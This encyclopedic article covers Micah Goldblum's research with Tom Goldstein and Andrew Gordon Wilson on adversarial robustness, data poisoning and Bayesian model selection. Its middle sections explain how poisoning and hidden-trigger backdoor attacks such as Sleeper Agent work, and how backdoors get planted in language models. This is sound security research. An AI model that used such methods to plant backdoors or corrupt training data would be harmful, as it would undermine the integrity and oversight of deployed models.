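# Micah Goldblum's research with Tom Goldstein and Andrew Gordon Wilson

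## Who Goldblum, Goldstein and Wilson are, and the terms their papers use

Micah Goldblum is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University. He works on deep learning, the training of neural networks (large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers) on data. Two subjects recur in his papers. One is security, meaning how an attacker can make a network go wrong and how to prevent it. The other is the theory of why networks give good answers on data they weren't trained on. His 2024 CV lists similar research interests, titled "Safe and reasonable AI" and "Mathematical and computational tools for understanding and improving neural networks".

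Goldblum did his early security work in Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland and his best-known theory in Andrew Gordon Wilson's group at New York University. The order of these jobs alone doesn't show whether he switched from security to theory or added theory and continued both.

### Career and present post

Goldblum took both his degrees in mathematics at Maryland. His current CV dates the bachelor's degree from 2010 to 2014 and the PhD from September 2014 to May 2020. He then stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher with Goldstein. His CV omits this job, but the Blavatnik Awards' *Micah Goldblum* page, written when he was a finalist for one of those prizes for young scientists in 2023, lists it. He must have held it at some point between May 2020 and September 2021, when he moved to New York University. His two advisers there were Wilson and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers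 of deep learning. He stayed until June 2024 and started at Columbia in July.

Micah Goldblum's home department at Columbia is electrical engineering, although the school's directory entry, Columbia Engineering's *Micah Goldblum*, lists him as an assistant professor of computer science. Nearly all other sources place him in electrical engineering, including his CV, that department's profile of him, and Allison Elliott's *Welcoming Our New Faculty for 2024* (2024), which announced the school's new hires. The computer science department omits him from its main list, Columbia University's *Faculty by Name*, but includes him on a separate page, Columbia University's *Affiliates*, with the title Assistant Professor of Electrical Engineering. The directory entry probably comes from that affiliation.

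### Who advised the PhD

Sources differ on who advised Goldblum's thesis, *Adversarial Robustness and Robust Meta-Learning for Neural Networks* (2020). The University of Maryland's repository lists one adviser, the mathematician Wojciech Czaja. The Blavatnik Awards page also names Czaja as the thesis adviser, and lists Goldstein only as the adviser for Goldblum's postdoc at Maryland.

Other sources name two advisers. The electrical engineering department's profile, Columbia University's *Micah Goldblum*, lists the PhD as "under Tom Goldstein and Wojciech Czaja", and Xintian Tina Wang (2024) credited the same two in *EE Welcomes New Faculty Member Micah Goldblum*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Micah Goldblum* entry also lists both, with Czaja first. Goldstein's group page at the University of Maryland includes Goldblum among its former members, as a PhD student in mathematics. The page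 names Czaja as the primary adviser of another former member, Zeyad Emam, but has no such note for Goldblum.

Goldblum's CV lists five papers from 2020, the year he finished his degree, and Goldstein is a coauthor of all five. Czaja is a coauthor of none, and first appears in 2021 on a paper about data poisoning. Liam Fowl, a fellow student who did a mathematics PhD at Maryland from 2016 to 2022 and wrote several papers with Goldblum, lists Goldstein (computer science) and Czaja (mathematics) as joint advisers on his CV. Goldblum most likely had the same arrangement, with Czaja as adviser of record in the department that granted the degree, and Goldstein, whose post was in computer science, as co-adviser and collaborator on the published research.

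### The thesis

The thesis has three parts, and its abstract begins with adversarial examples, small changes to an input that "easily fool neural networks" though a person often cannot see them. The first part uses a study of algorithmic trading to argue that these examples matter. Trading programs read a market's stream of buy and sell orders, and anyone can add to that stream, so an attacker has an obvious way to interfere and an obvious motive. Goldblum, Goldstein and four others published a paper on this in 2021.

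The second part develops defences, especially for cases with little training data. Here Goldblum relies on meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. This part seems to match Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein's 2020 paper, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*. They argued that existing defences for image classifiers needed large training sets and a lot of computation, while the methods that could learn from a few examples were highly vulnerable to attack. They wanted one network that could both learn from a few examples and resist attack.

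The last part of the thesis is the most relevant to whether Goldblum changed subject. It covers several properties of networks that the abstract describes as of interest "beyond robustness to adversarial examples" and as extending to deep learning in general. Goldblum finished the thesis sixteen months before he started in Wilson's group, so he already had some interest in how networks behave apart from attacks while he was at Maryland, though this part of the thesis comes third, after two on security.

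### The two groups

Goldstein came to machine learning from applied mathematics. According to his University of Maryland department biography, *Tom Goldstein*, he received a mathematics PhD from UCLA in 2010, then worked as a research scientist at Rice and Stanford. He specialized in optimization, which means designing methods to find the settings that make some quantity, such as a model's error, as small as possible. He applied it to computer vision and signal processing, on hardware ranging from computing clusters to small integrated circuits. Most of the students who left his group between 2017 and 2019 had similar interests. Sohil Shah used large-scale optimization on vision problems, and Soham De and Zheng Xu worked on optimization methods and distributed computing. The group also studied security. Ali Shafahi worked on attacks on the inputs and training data of classifiers, and Ronny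 Huang worked on poisoning.

Security was already a large, well-funded part of Goldstein's work when Goldblum's first papers with him came out in 2020. In April of that year, Maria Herd reported in Maryland Today's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures* that Goldstein would lead a four-year project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team wanted defences that held up in experiments, mathematical proofs that certain attacks could not get through, and a better theory of why the systems are vulnerable. The department's announcement, University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*, lists some of the attacks the group was already studying: audio clips altered to slip past copyright detectors, clothing that hides its wearer from person-tracking software, and buy and sell orders that confuse trading bots. Goldblum's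 thesis opens with the subject of attacks on trading bots.

Wilson's group at New York University started from a different question. Its *Group* page gives its aim as "to understand the foundations of generalization, learning, and decision making", with new practical methods as the result. That description dates from 2026, and some of its topics, such as large language models, may have been added after Goldblum arrived in September 2021. The papers he published with Wilson and Wilson's students in 2022 are a better guide to the group's interests when he arrived. One, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference ICML, examined a standard Bayesian way of choosing between models. In another, they looked for mathematical guarantees on a network's error on new data that were tight enough to be informative. A third used earlier training on one task to set the starting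 assumptions for another. All three papers are about probabilistic modelling, where a researcher attaches probabilities to the possible settings of a model instead of committing to a single best one, and none involves an attacker.

### The terms, with one example

Take a small classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers. The network also has its own adjustable numbers, the weights $w$, and from $x$ and $w$ it computes a probability that the picture shows a dog. Training starts from 1,000 photographs with correct labels, half of them cats, and adjusts $w$ to make the average error small:

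$$L(w)=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output for photograph $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the output moves away from the label.

Suppose that after training the classifier gets all 1,000 photographs right. A program that merely stored them with their labels would do the same, so the classifier has to be tested on photographs it did not train on. If it gets 93% of those right, it generalizes fairly well, but at 50% it is no better than a coin toss, whatever its training score. **Generalization** is performance on data from outside the training set. Theorists are puzzled that a network with more than enough weights to memorize its training data often generalizes well anyway.

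Part of the answer must be that training favors some of the settings that fit the data over others. Suppose that in all 1,000 photographs the dogs are on grass and the cats are indoors. One setting of the weights might respond to the animal's shape and another to green pixels. Both fit the training data perfectly, but only the first will correctly classify a dog on a sofa. The data can't determine which setting training produces, so that depends on the method, which includes how the network's layers connect, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and any penalty on complicated solutions. The method's preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well is its **inductive bias**. This bias isn't a defect, because without one the classifier would have no basis for any answer about a new photograph.

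Bayesian statistics gives a way to write such a preference down in numbers. The **prior** is the probability that each setting of the weights has before anyone looks at the data, and the **posterior** is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, with $D$ standing for the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Suppose the shape setting and the grass setting are the only two candidates, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. If both give the labels of the 1,000 photographs the same probability, the posterior is still 0.8 and 0.2. The preference for the shape setting then comes entirely from the prior, which is how a prior can express an inductive bias. Now suppose we add a photograph of a dog on a sofa, and the shape setting gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.9 while the grass setting gives it 0.3. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.72 and 0.06, which add up to 0.78, so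 the posterior for the shape setting rises to 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92. A fully Bayesian classifier would keep both settings and average their predictions, weighted 0.92 and 0.08. A real network has far too many possible settings to list, so in practice researchers have to approximate the posterior, which is much of the difficulty of Bayesian deep learning.

The security terms all need an attacker. An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change $\delta$ to one photograph that makes the loss as large as possible:

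$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{with every}\quad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change too small to notice. A common choice is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A simplified classifier shows how such small changes can alter an answer. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "dog" if the total is above zero and "cat" otherwise. Suppose a dog photograph scores 3, a confident and correct answer, and the weights have an average size of 0.05. The attacker shifts every value by 0.031 in whichever direction lowers the total. Each shift lowers it by only about 0.0016 on average, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 4.8. The score drops to −1.8 and the answer becomes "cat". Real networks are more complicated, but they too have thousands of inputs that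 an attacker can change at once.

**Adversarial robustness** is a model's ability to stay correct on such inputs, but good generalization does not guarantee it. A classifier with no defence can score 93% on ordinary new photographs and close to zero when each one is altered by the worst possible small change.

In **data poisoning** the attacker gets in earlier and alters the training data. Suppose the 1,000 photographs came from the internet and the attacker posted 10 of them, with changes too faint to see. The owner of the classifier then trains it in the normal way, and the result misbehaves: it might do badly on everything, or get one particular photograph wrong that the attacker cares about. This is a harder problem for the attacker than making an adversarial example, because there are no fixed weights to work against. The weights themselves depend on the changes:

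$$\max_{\delta}\ A\big(w^{*}(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(\delta)=\arg\min_{w}L(w;\delta)$$

$A$ measures how fully the attacker achieves his goal, and $w^{*}(\delta)$ is the result of training on the altered photographs. Testing a single candidate $\delta$ exactly would require training a whole network, so practical attacks use shortcuts.

A **backdoor** is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The simplest way to plant one is by poisoning the training data. For example, an attacker pastes a small yellow square into the corner of some cat photographs, labels them "dog", and slips them into the training set. The classifier learns to associate the square with "dog", so it then labels any cat photograph with the square as a dog. On photographs without the square it may still get its 93%, so an owner who checks it only on ordinary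 new photographs will find nothing wrong.

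## At Maryland with Goldstein, 2019 to 2021: attacks, defences and tests of deep learning theory

Two of the papers Goldblum and Goldstein published in 2020 first appeared online in 2019. One, from May, presents a defence against adversarial examples. The other, from October, tests four common beliefs about why neural networks work. Their later Maryland papers were mostly about poisoning, but they came back to theory in 2021. Nearly all the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing is right 10% of the time.

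### Robustness for small networks

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step an algorithm attacks the current network, and the network then trains on the attacked images with their correct labels. Large networks tend to become more robust than small ones this way, but a phone can't easily run a large network. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, tried to transfer a large network's robustness to a small one. Their largest network, a WideResNet, has about 46 million weights. The small one, MobileNetV2, has 2.3 million and needs about 1.4% as much arithmetic per image.

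They started from knowledge distillation, an existing method that trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher gives a probability for every class, which is more informative than a label alone. Ordinary distillation, which uses unaltered photographs, sometimes passes on robustness too. One teacher that classified 44% of attacked images correctly produced a student that scored 38%. But a more robust teacher, which scored 57%, produced a student that scored only 22%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, a teacher that scored 28% produced a student that scored about 1%.

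Goldblum and Fowl's remedy was to attack the student during distillation. The teacher sees the clean photograph $x$, the student sees the attacked version $x+\delta$, and the student trains to give the teacher's answer anyway:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_w^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S_w^t(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$S_w$ is the student and $T$ is the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the first term is zero when the student's probabilities for the attacked image match the teacher's for the clean one. $\delta$ is the change within the limit $\varepsilon$ that most increases the student's loss on the correct label, and the algorithm has to recompute it as the student changes. The second term is the student's ordinary loss on the clean image with its true label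 $y$.

$\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. In most of the experiments it was 1, which removes the second term. Each network's raw scores are divided by the temperature $t$ before they become probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. This also shrinks the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, and the factor $t^2$ compensates for that.

The main results on CIFAR-10, for attacks of up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, were:

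| Network | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet teacher | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| MobileNetV2, ordinary distillation | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| MobileNetV2, adversarial training without a teacher | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| MobileNetV2, adversarially robust distillation | 82.6% | 50.4% |

The new method clearly beats ordinary distillation, and it gains 3.5 percentage points over adversarial training of the same small network, which is the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-100 the student reached 27.6%, against 22.8% for adversarial training, and nearly matched its teacher. Much of the benefit seems to come from the attacked images rather than the teacher's robustness, since even a WideResNet teacher with no defence produced a student that reached 42.5% on CIFAR-10. The best students still got about half of the attacked images wrong. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*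 (2026) examines why some robust teachers produce poor students, which researchers still don't fully understand.

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein developed adversarial querying, a meta-learning method for learning robustly from a few examples. It trains a network on small tasks, each with some examples to learn from and some images to be tested on. The algorithm attacks only the test images, so the network learns how to become robust from clean examples.

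### Retesting the published poisoning attacks

By the end of 2020 there were enough poisoning attacks to need a classification. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by nine researchers from Maryland, MIT, Illinois and Berkeley, divided the field into three:

- **Training-only attacks**, where the attacker alters the training data and nothing else. The survey groups them by how the attacker computes the changes, and by whether the victim trains a network from scratch or adapts an existing one.
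- **Backdoor attacks**, where the attacker also has to put a trigger into the input later. Some of these work on any network and others exploit a particular design.
- **Defences**, which either detect the tampering or produce a sound model in spite of it.

A classification can't show which attacks are dangerous, and the published success rates were little help because each group had tested its attack differently. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues retested four well-known attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). Two were training-only attacks aimed at a single target image. In feature collision, the attacker alters training images until their internal representations in the network are very close to the target's, so that the network gives the target their label. The convex polytope attack instead surrounds the target's representation with those of the altered images. The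 other two, the clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks, plant backdoors.

They first rebuilt each attack's original test, then changed one condition at a time. Each experiment had 100 trials with randomly chosen targets. Two of the original papers had used only 30 and 50 trials, mostly on a single pair of classes. In the rebuilt tests, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, convex polytope in 88%, the clean-label backdoor in 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%.

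Fairly ordinary changes greatly reduced these rates. When the victim trained with random flips and crops of the images, as most practitioners do, feature collision fell to 51% and convex polytope to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor fell to 18% against ResNet-18, a much more common network than the one in its original test. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. That matters for attacks on physical objects, which never look exactly the same twice. Some of the supposedly clean poisoned images were also visibly distorted.

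Schwarzschild and Goldblum then set up a common benchmark that put the same limit on visible changes for every attack. When the victim model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, each of the four attacks researchers cited most succeeded less than 3% of the time. Witches' Brew, a newer attack, succeeded 26% of the time. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, Witches' Brew reached 32% and another newer attack reached 44%.

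Goldstein coauthored the original papers on feature collision, convex polytope and Witches' Brew. The benchmark ranked one of these attacks first on CIFAR-10 but weakened the case for the other two, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-promotion. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) discusses the same doubt.

### Poisoning to protect data

Some poisoning is meant to make a network fail on everything. In these cases, the "attacker" may be the rightful owner of the data. For example, a social media company could make faint changes to its users' photographs before publishing them, so that any network trained on scraped copies would be useless.

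As with other poisoning, an exact calculation of the best changes would have to run through the whole of training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got round this with a network that they had already trained on clean data, keeping its weights $w_0$ fixed:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_{w_0}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{with every}\quad |\delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon$$

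This amounts to making an adversarial example from every training photograph. They kept the original labels and trained new networks from scratch on the altered photographs.

A ResNet-18 trained this way classified only 6.25% of ordinary test images correctly, which is worse than guessing. After training on clean images, it classified 94.56% correctly. The best earlier method had reduced accuracy to 19.85%, and random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the basic method was weaker and cut accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. A variant that pushed all the images of one class towards the same wrong class cut it to 1.45%.

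Fowl and Chiang's group explains the worse-than-guessing result by saying that the altered images teach a new network to link patterns with the wrong labels. To make a network mistake a dog for a cat, the attack adds faint patterns that networks use to recognize cats. The image is still labelled "dog", so a new network learns to associate cat patterns with dogs, and then classifies real cats as dogs. The group checked this by giving each altered image the label that the original network had wrongly assigned to it. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the altered images did contain useful information, but their earlier labels didn't match it.

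The same paper reports two weaknesses in the protection. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to 83%, although it is slow and lowers accuracy somewhat even on clean data. The protection also fails unless nearly all of the victim's data is poisoned. When one image in ten was clean, a network reached 85%, compared with 82% from the clean images alone, so the poisoned photographs were of little use to the scraper but did no damage.

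Two years later, several of the same researchers questioned whether such data is protected at all. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla et al., 2023), which Goldblum and Goldstein co-wrote, examined networks trained on eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network, using 5,000 clean images. If poisoning had kept the networks from learning anything useful, they should have done no better than a network with random weights, which reached 36% accuracy. Six of the eleven beat that by at least ten points. The network trained on data poisoned with Fowl and Chiang's method did best, at 70%.

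This shows that a network can learn information from photographs whose owner believes they are protected. It wouldn't be a sensible way to steal data, though, because by Fowl and Chiang's figures, anyone with 5,000 clean images could reach about 82% by training on those alone. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also described a way to remove one common type of poison with little computation, and pointed out that an owner can't change photographs that others have already copied. The protection would therefore have to work against every method invented later.

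### Sleeper Agent

Anyone who looks through the training data for the simple backdoor may notice the yellow squares and the wrong labels. In a hidden-trigger attack, the training images have correct labels and no trigger, only faint changes. Earlier attacks of this kind did not work on networks trained from scratch.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, a paper that Goldblum and Goldstein also co-wrote, got one to work by matching gradients, the same idea as in Witches' Brew. Suppose an attacker could train the victim's network directly on images with the trigger and the wrong label. Each step would move the weights in some direction, $g_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker can't do that, but he can choose changes $\delta$ to ordinary training images so that the step they cause, $g_{\text{train}}$, points in nearly the same direction:

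$$\min_{\delta}\ 1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}(\delta)\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}(\delta)\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the whole expression is zero when the directions are the same. The network then learns the backdoor as a side effect of training on correctly labelled pictures.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, the trigger worked 85% of the time on a ResNet-18, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.3% to 92.2%. In a comparison across three network designs, Sleeper Agent had an average success rate of 80%, compared with about 4% for each of two earlier attacks. On ImageNet, it succeeded 44% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered.

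These figures depend on favourable conditions. The main tests allowed changes of up to 16 colour steps, twice the limit in Schwarzschild and Goldblum's benchmark, and at 8 steps the success rate was 37%. The attacker also knew the victim's network design. When the attack was prepared on a single ResNet-18 and the victim used a different design, it worked about 30% of the time, though preparing it on several designs at once raised that to over 50%. Results also varied widely between pairs of classes. On the other hand, the defences that reduced the attack most had serious drawbacks. One cut its success rate to 13% but also lowered ordinary accuracy to 70%.

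### Poisoning research in 2026

Goldblum published another poisoning paper in 2024, on attacks that use diffusion models (a type of image generator), but much recent work by others is about language models, where the trigger can be a word, a sentence structure or a writing style. Blocking one triggering phrase does little if the attacker can keep writing new ones, so the defender needs to find the rule that decides what counts as a trigger.

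Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot make that rule as hard to recover as a cryptographic key if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. To plant the backdoor, training has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

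Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together with the number of examples when the secret key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key was based on a hard problem from cryptography.

The result favours defenders, but only under demanding conditions. The defender must have the model's weights and a representative sample of inputs labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, and getting that sample may be the hardest part. Kaneko's proof also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret rule, so it seems not to cover Sleeper Agent, which leaves every label correct and puts all its information into the changes to the images.

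### Tests of deep learning theory

Theorists often study simplified networks because real ones are too complicated for proofs. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) checked whether four ideas from that work hold for the networks people use in practice.

One claim Goldblum and his coauthors tested was that training never gets stuck at a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves but that is much worse than the best available. They proved that such settings exist in standard multilayer networks. These networks owe their flexibility to a step that sets negative values to zero. If the constants added in each layer are large enough, no value is negative for any training image, so the network behaves exactly like a simple linear classifier and has the same local minima. When they started a network near such a point, its loss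 stayed at 1.57 throughout training, whereas the usual starting point avoided bad minima and led to a loss of 0.006.

They also tested the belief that networks with small weights generalize better. Practitioners commonly use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and it helps. Goldblum's group replaced it with a penalty that pulled the overall size of the weights towards a fixed value, larger than the one weight decay produces. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, a ResNet-18 scored 93.5% with no penalty, 94.1% with weight decay and 94.9% with the new penalty. When the data were prepared differently, the new penalty's advantage over weight decay shrank to about 0.2 points, and for MobileNetV2 it disappeared. These results are weak evidence that larger weights are better, but they cast doubt on the idea that weight decay works by keeping weights small.

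A third idea, from the theory of extremely wide networks, is that the neural tangent kernel barely changes during training. This kernel measures how similarly the network treats two images. The group compared it on 25 random images before and after training. The prediction held for simple convolutional networks, apart from a change in the kernel's scale. For ResNets, contrary to the theory, the kernel changed more as the networks got wider.

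The last test was of a proposal by some researchers that low-rank layers, whose weights use few independent directions, generalize better and resist attacks better. After adversarial training, however, a low-rank ResNet-18 classified 33.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 35.4% for a standard one and 35.6% for a high-rank one. These figures fit the paper's conclusion that rank has little or no effect, but some others do not. Without adversarial training, and under a much weaker attack, the high-rank network scored 22% and the other two about 32%.

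In 2021 Goldblum returned to generalization with three of the same coauthors: Goldstein, Jonas Geiping and Michael Moeller. Networks normally train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after looking at a small random batch of images. The randomness adds noise to each step, and many researchers thought this noise was the reason networks generalize. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to do without it by using all 50,000 images for every step. They began with the usual settings and changed them in stages:

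| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All images at every step, usual settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler start | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Added penalty, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

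Most of the 20-point gap closed once training was longer and more stable, which suggests that the usual settings simply suit small batches. The penalty closed the rest. Earlier theorists had worked out that training on small batches behaves roughly as if it were minimizing a slightly different loss:

$$L(w)+\frac{\tau}{4|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal{B}}\big\|\nabla L_B(w)\big\|^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the step size, $\mathcal{B}$ is the collection of batches and $L_B$ is the average loss on batch $B$. The extra term favours weights at which the loss is nearly flat for each batch, not just for the data as a whole. This preference is what Bayesian and learning theorists call an inductive bias. Geiping and colleagues added the term explicitly, using fixed blocks of images so that no randomness was involved. Adding it to ordinary small-batch training made almost no difference, as one would expect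 if such training already had this bias.

The only randomness left in these runs was in how the images were flipped and cropped. The group replaced this with a fixed set of altered images, made in advance and ten times as large as the original training set, and still reached 95.11%. Without altered images, the full-data method scored 89.2% and well-tuned small-batch training 90.1%. So small-batch noise isn't necessary, at least for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, but small-batch training is still the practical choice because every full-data step requires a pass through the whole training set.

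## At New York University with Wilson, 2021 to 2024: Bayesian model choice and generalization bounds

Goldblum's best-known paper from Wilson's group is about choosing between models that all fit the data. The standard Bayesian tool for this is the **marginal likelihood**, the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the whole training set. It is the denominator $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule. For the single photograph of a dog on a sofa, it was the 0.78 that the shape and grass settings together gave to the label "dog". In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers were using this number to predict something it doesn't measure. The paper won Lotfi and colleagues their ICML award.

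### Scores before and after learning

The marginal likelihood penalizes needless flexibility without an explicit penalty term. Every model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the datasets it could produce. A model limited to straight lines spreads it over few datasets, and a polynomial with 100 terms spreads it over many more. If the data lie on a line, both models can fit them, but the straight-line model gave them a much higher probability in advance. Lotfi's group accepts this as a way of comparing fixed theories. For example, general relativity scores well on Mercury's orbit because it allowed hardly any other orbit.

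A neural network is different, because people use it only after training has changed it. The difficulty shows up when the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is written as a sum:

$$\log p(D\mid M)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_{<i},M)$$

$M$ is the model with its prior, $D_i$ is data point $i$, and $D_{<i}$ is the points before it. Each term scores the model's prediction of one point from the earlier ones. For a label, a perfect score is 0 and worse predictions are more negative. The first term depends only on the prior and the last on a model that has learned from almost all the data, but both count equally.

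Suppose model A scores −5, −1, −0.1 and −0.1 on four points, and model B scores −1 on each. The totals are −6.2 and −4, so B ranks higher. But on the third and fourth points A gives the correct label a probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.37 for B, so A is the better choice for predicting a fifth. If each model kept its latest score, A's total would pass B's at the seventh point.

The conditional marginal likelihood leaves out the first $m-1$ terms:

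$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_{<i},M)=\log p(D_{\ge m}\mid D_{<m},M)$$

With $m=3$, A scores −0.2 and B scores −2. The score depends on the order of the data, so in some experiments the group averaged it over many random orders. Statisticians had already proposed versions of this score for other purposes, but Lotfi and Goldblum's group were the first to use it to compare neural networks and tune their settings.

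### The experiments

The clearest test uses curves made of sine and cosine waves, because the exact marginal likelihood is easy to compute for them. The group generated 100 noisy points from a curve with nine frequencies and compared a model with nine frequencies to a model with three, which can't represent the curve. The larger model predicted new points better once it had been trained on about 50. But its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, and the smaller model kept the higher score until there were 297 points. The conditional marginal likelihood, computed after the models had learned from 85 points, was higher for the larger model.

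The problem was the larger model's prior, which gave all nine frequencies equal strength even though the higher ones were much weaker in the true curve. When the group gave the model a prior with the same fall-off, it did about as well as the small model on few points and as well as the original large model on many. Its marginal likelihood was also high.

The exact marginal likelihood is impractical to compute for real networks, so researchers use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a single bell-shaped curve around the trained weights. Lotfi and colleagues applied it to 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied how tightly the prior held the weights near zero. With a tight prior, networks with a higher marginal likelihood were generally more accurate. With looser priors the correlation turned negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed.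 The conditional marginal likelihood stayed positively correlated with accuracy throughout.

However, the correlation became positive again when the group tuned the prior's tightness separately for each layer, as advocates of the marginal likelihood recommend. The group objects that the theory does not specify how many such settings to tune. With one setting for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks.

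They also tried maximizing the conditional score in deep kernel learning, where a network's outputs feed a Gaussian process (a probabilistic model of curves). Training normally chooses the network's weights by maximizing the marginal likelihood. On small regression datasets, using the conditional score instead gave better predictions when there were few training points, and the gap closed as the number grew.

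The evidence from transfer between tasks is weaker. In a test of estimating head angle from photographs, the mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel and from 0.10 to 0.076 with another, but the standard errors were as large as 0.08. In a test on handwritten characters, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel and from 75.1% to 76.0% with another, but fell from 76.0% to 75.6% with a third.

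### Criticism and defence

Andreas Kirsch, an Oxford researcher whom the paper thanks for discussions, became a critic of the conditional score. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, points out that the score still adds up part of the learning curve. If one model scores −3 and then −0.1 after the cut-off, and another scores −1 twice, the second wins by −2 to −3.1, although the first now predicts better. The original fault can therefore recur later in the data. Kirsch expects this when data are limited and the models that could eventually come closest to the truth have the least suitable priors, as was the case for the nine-frequency model. He also wrote a longer review for the ICLR conference's blog track, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, which questions how well the score works in deep learning.

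A late enough cut-off avoids the problem, but then the score is much like ordinary validation, which means testing on held-back data. In the image experiments, the group trained each network on 80% of the data, used 5% to adjust the Laplace approximation and computed the score on the remaining 15%. They don't seem to have published a separate reply to Kirsch, but they discuss the resemblance in their paper and don't treat it as a defect. In their comparison, the validation loss of the averaged model tracked accuracy about as well as the conditional score did.

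The conditional score still differs from validation in that it judges the held-back points jointly. For example, a model might have two equally probable settings of its weights, one giving the correct labels of two photographs probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other giving them 0.9 and 0.1. On average each label gets 0.5, so validation gives the pair 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The joint probability is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.09. A model that always gave each correct label 0.5 would get 0.25 both ways. The conditional score can therefore separate two models whose individual predictions are identical, which doesn't help someone who only wants accurate labels. Validation by log-likelihood has problems too. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives simple examples in which it contradicts other ways of comparing models.

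The main defence of the original marginal likelihood comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which uses the distance between a model's prior and posterior to bound its error. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that under these theorems a high marginal likelihood guarantees good performance on new data, and calls the debate "far from concluded". Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but say it applies only to a model fixed before anyone looks at the data. Comparing $k$ models adds $\ln k$ to the penalty, and tuning a prior continuously amounts to comparing infinitely many, so the guarantee is lost. That seems a good answer for tuned priors, but the *Primer*'s point still holds for a short list of models drawn up in advance.

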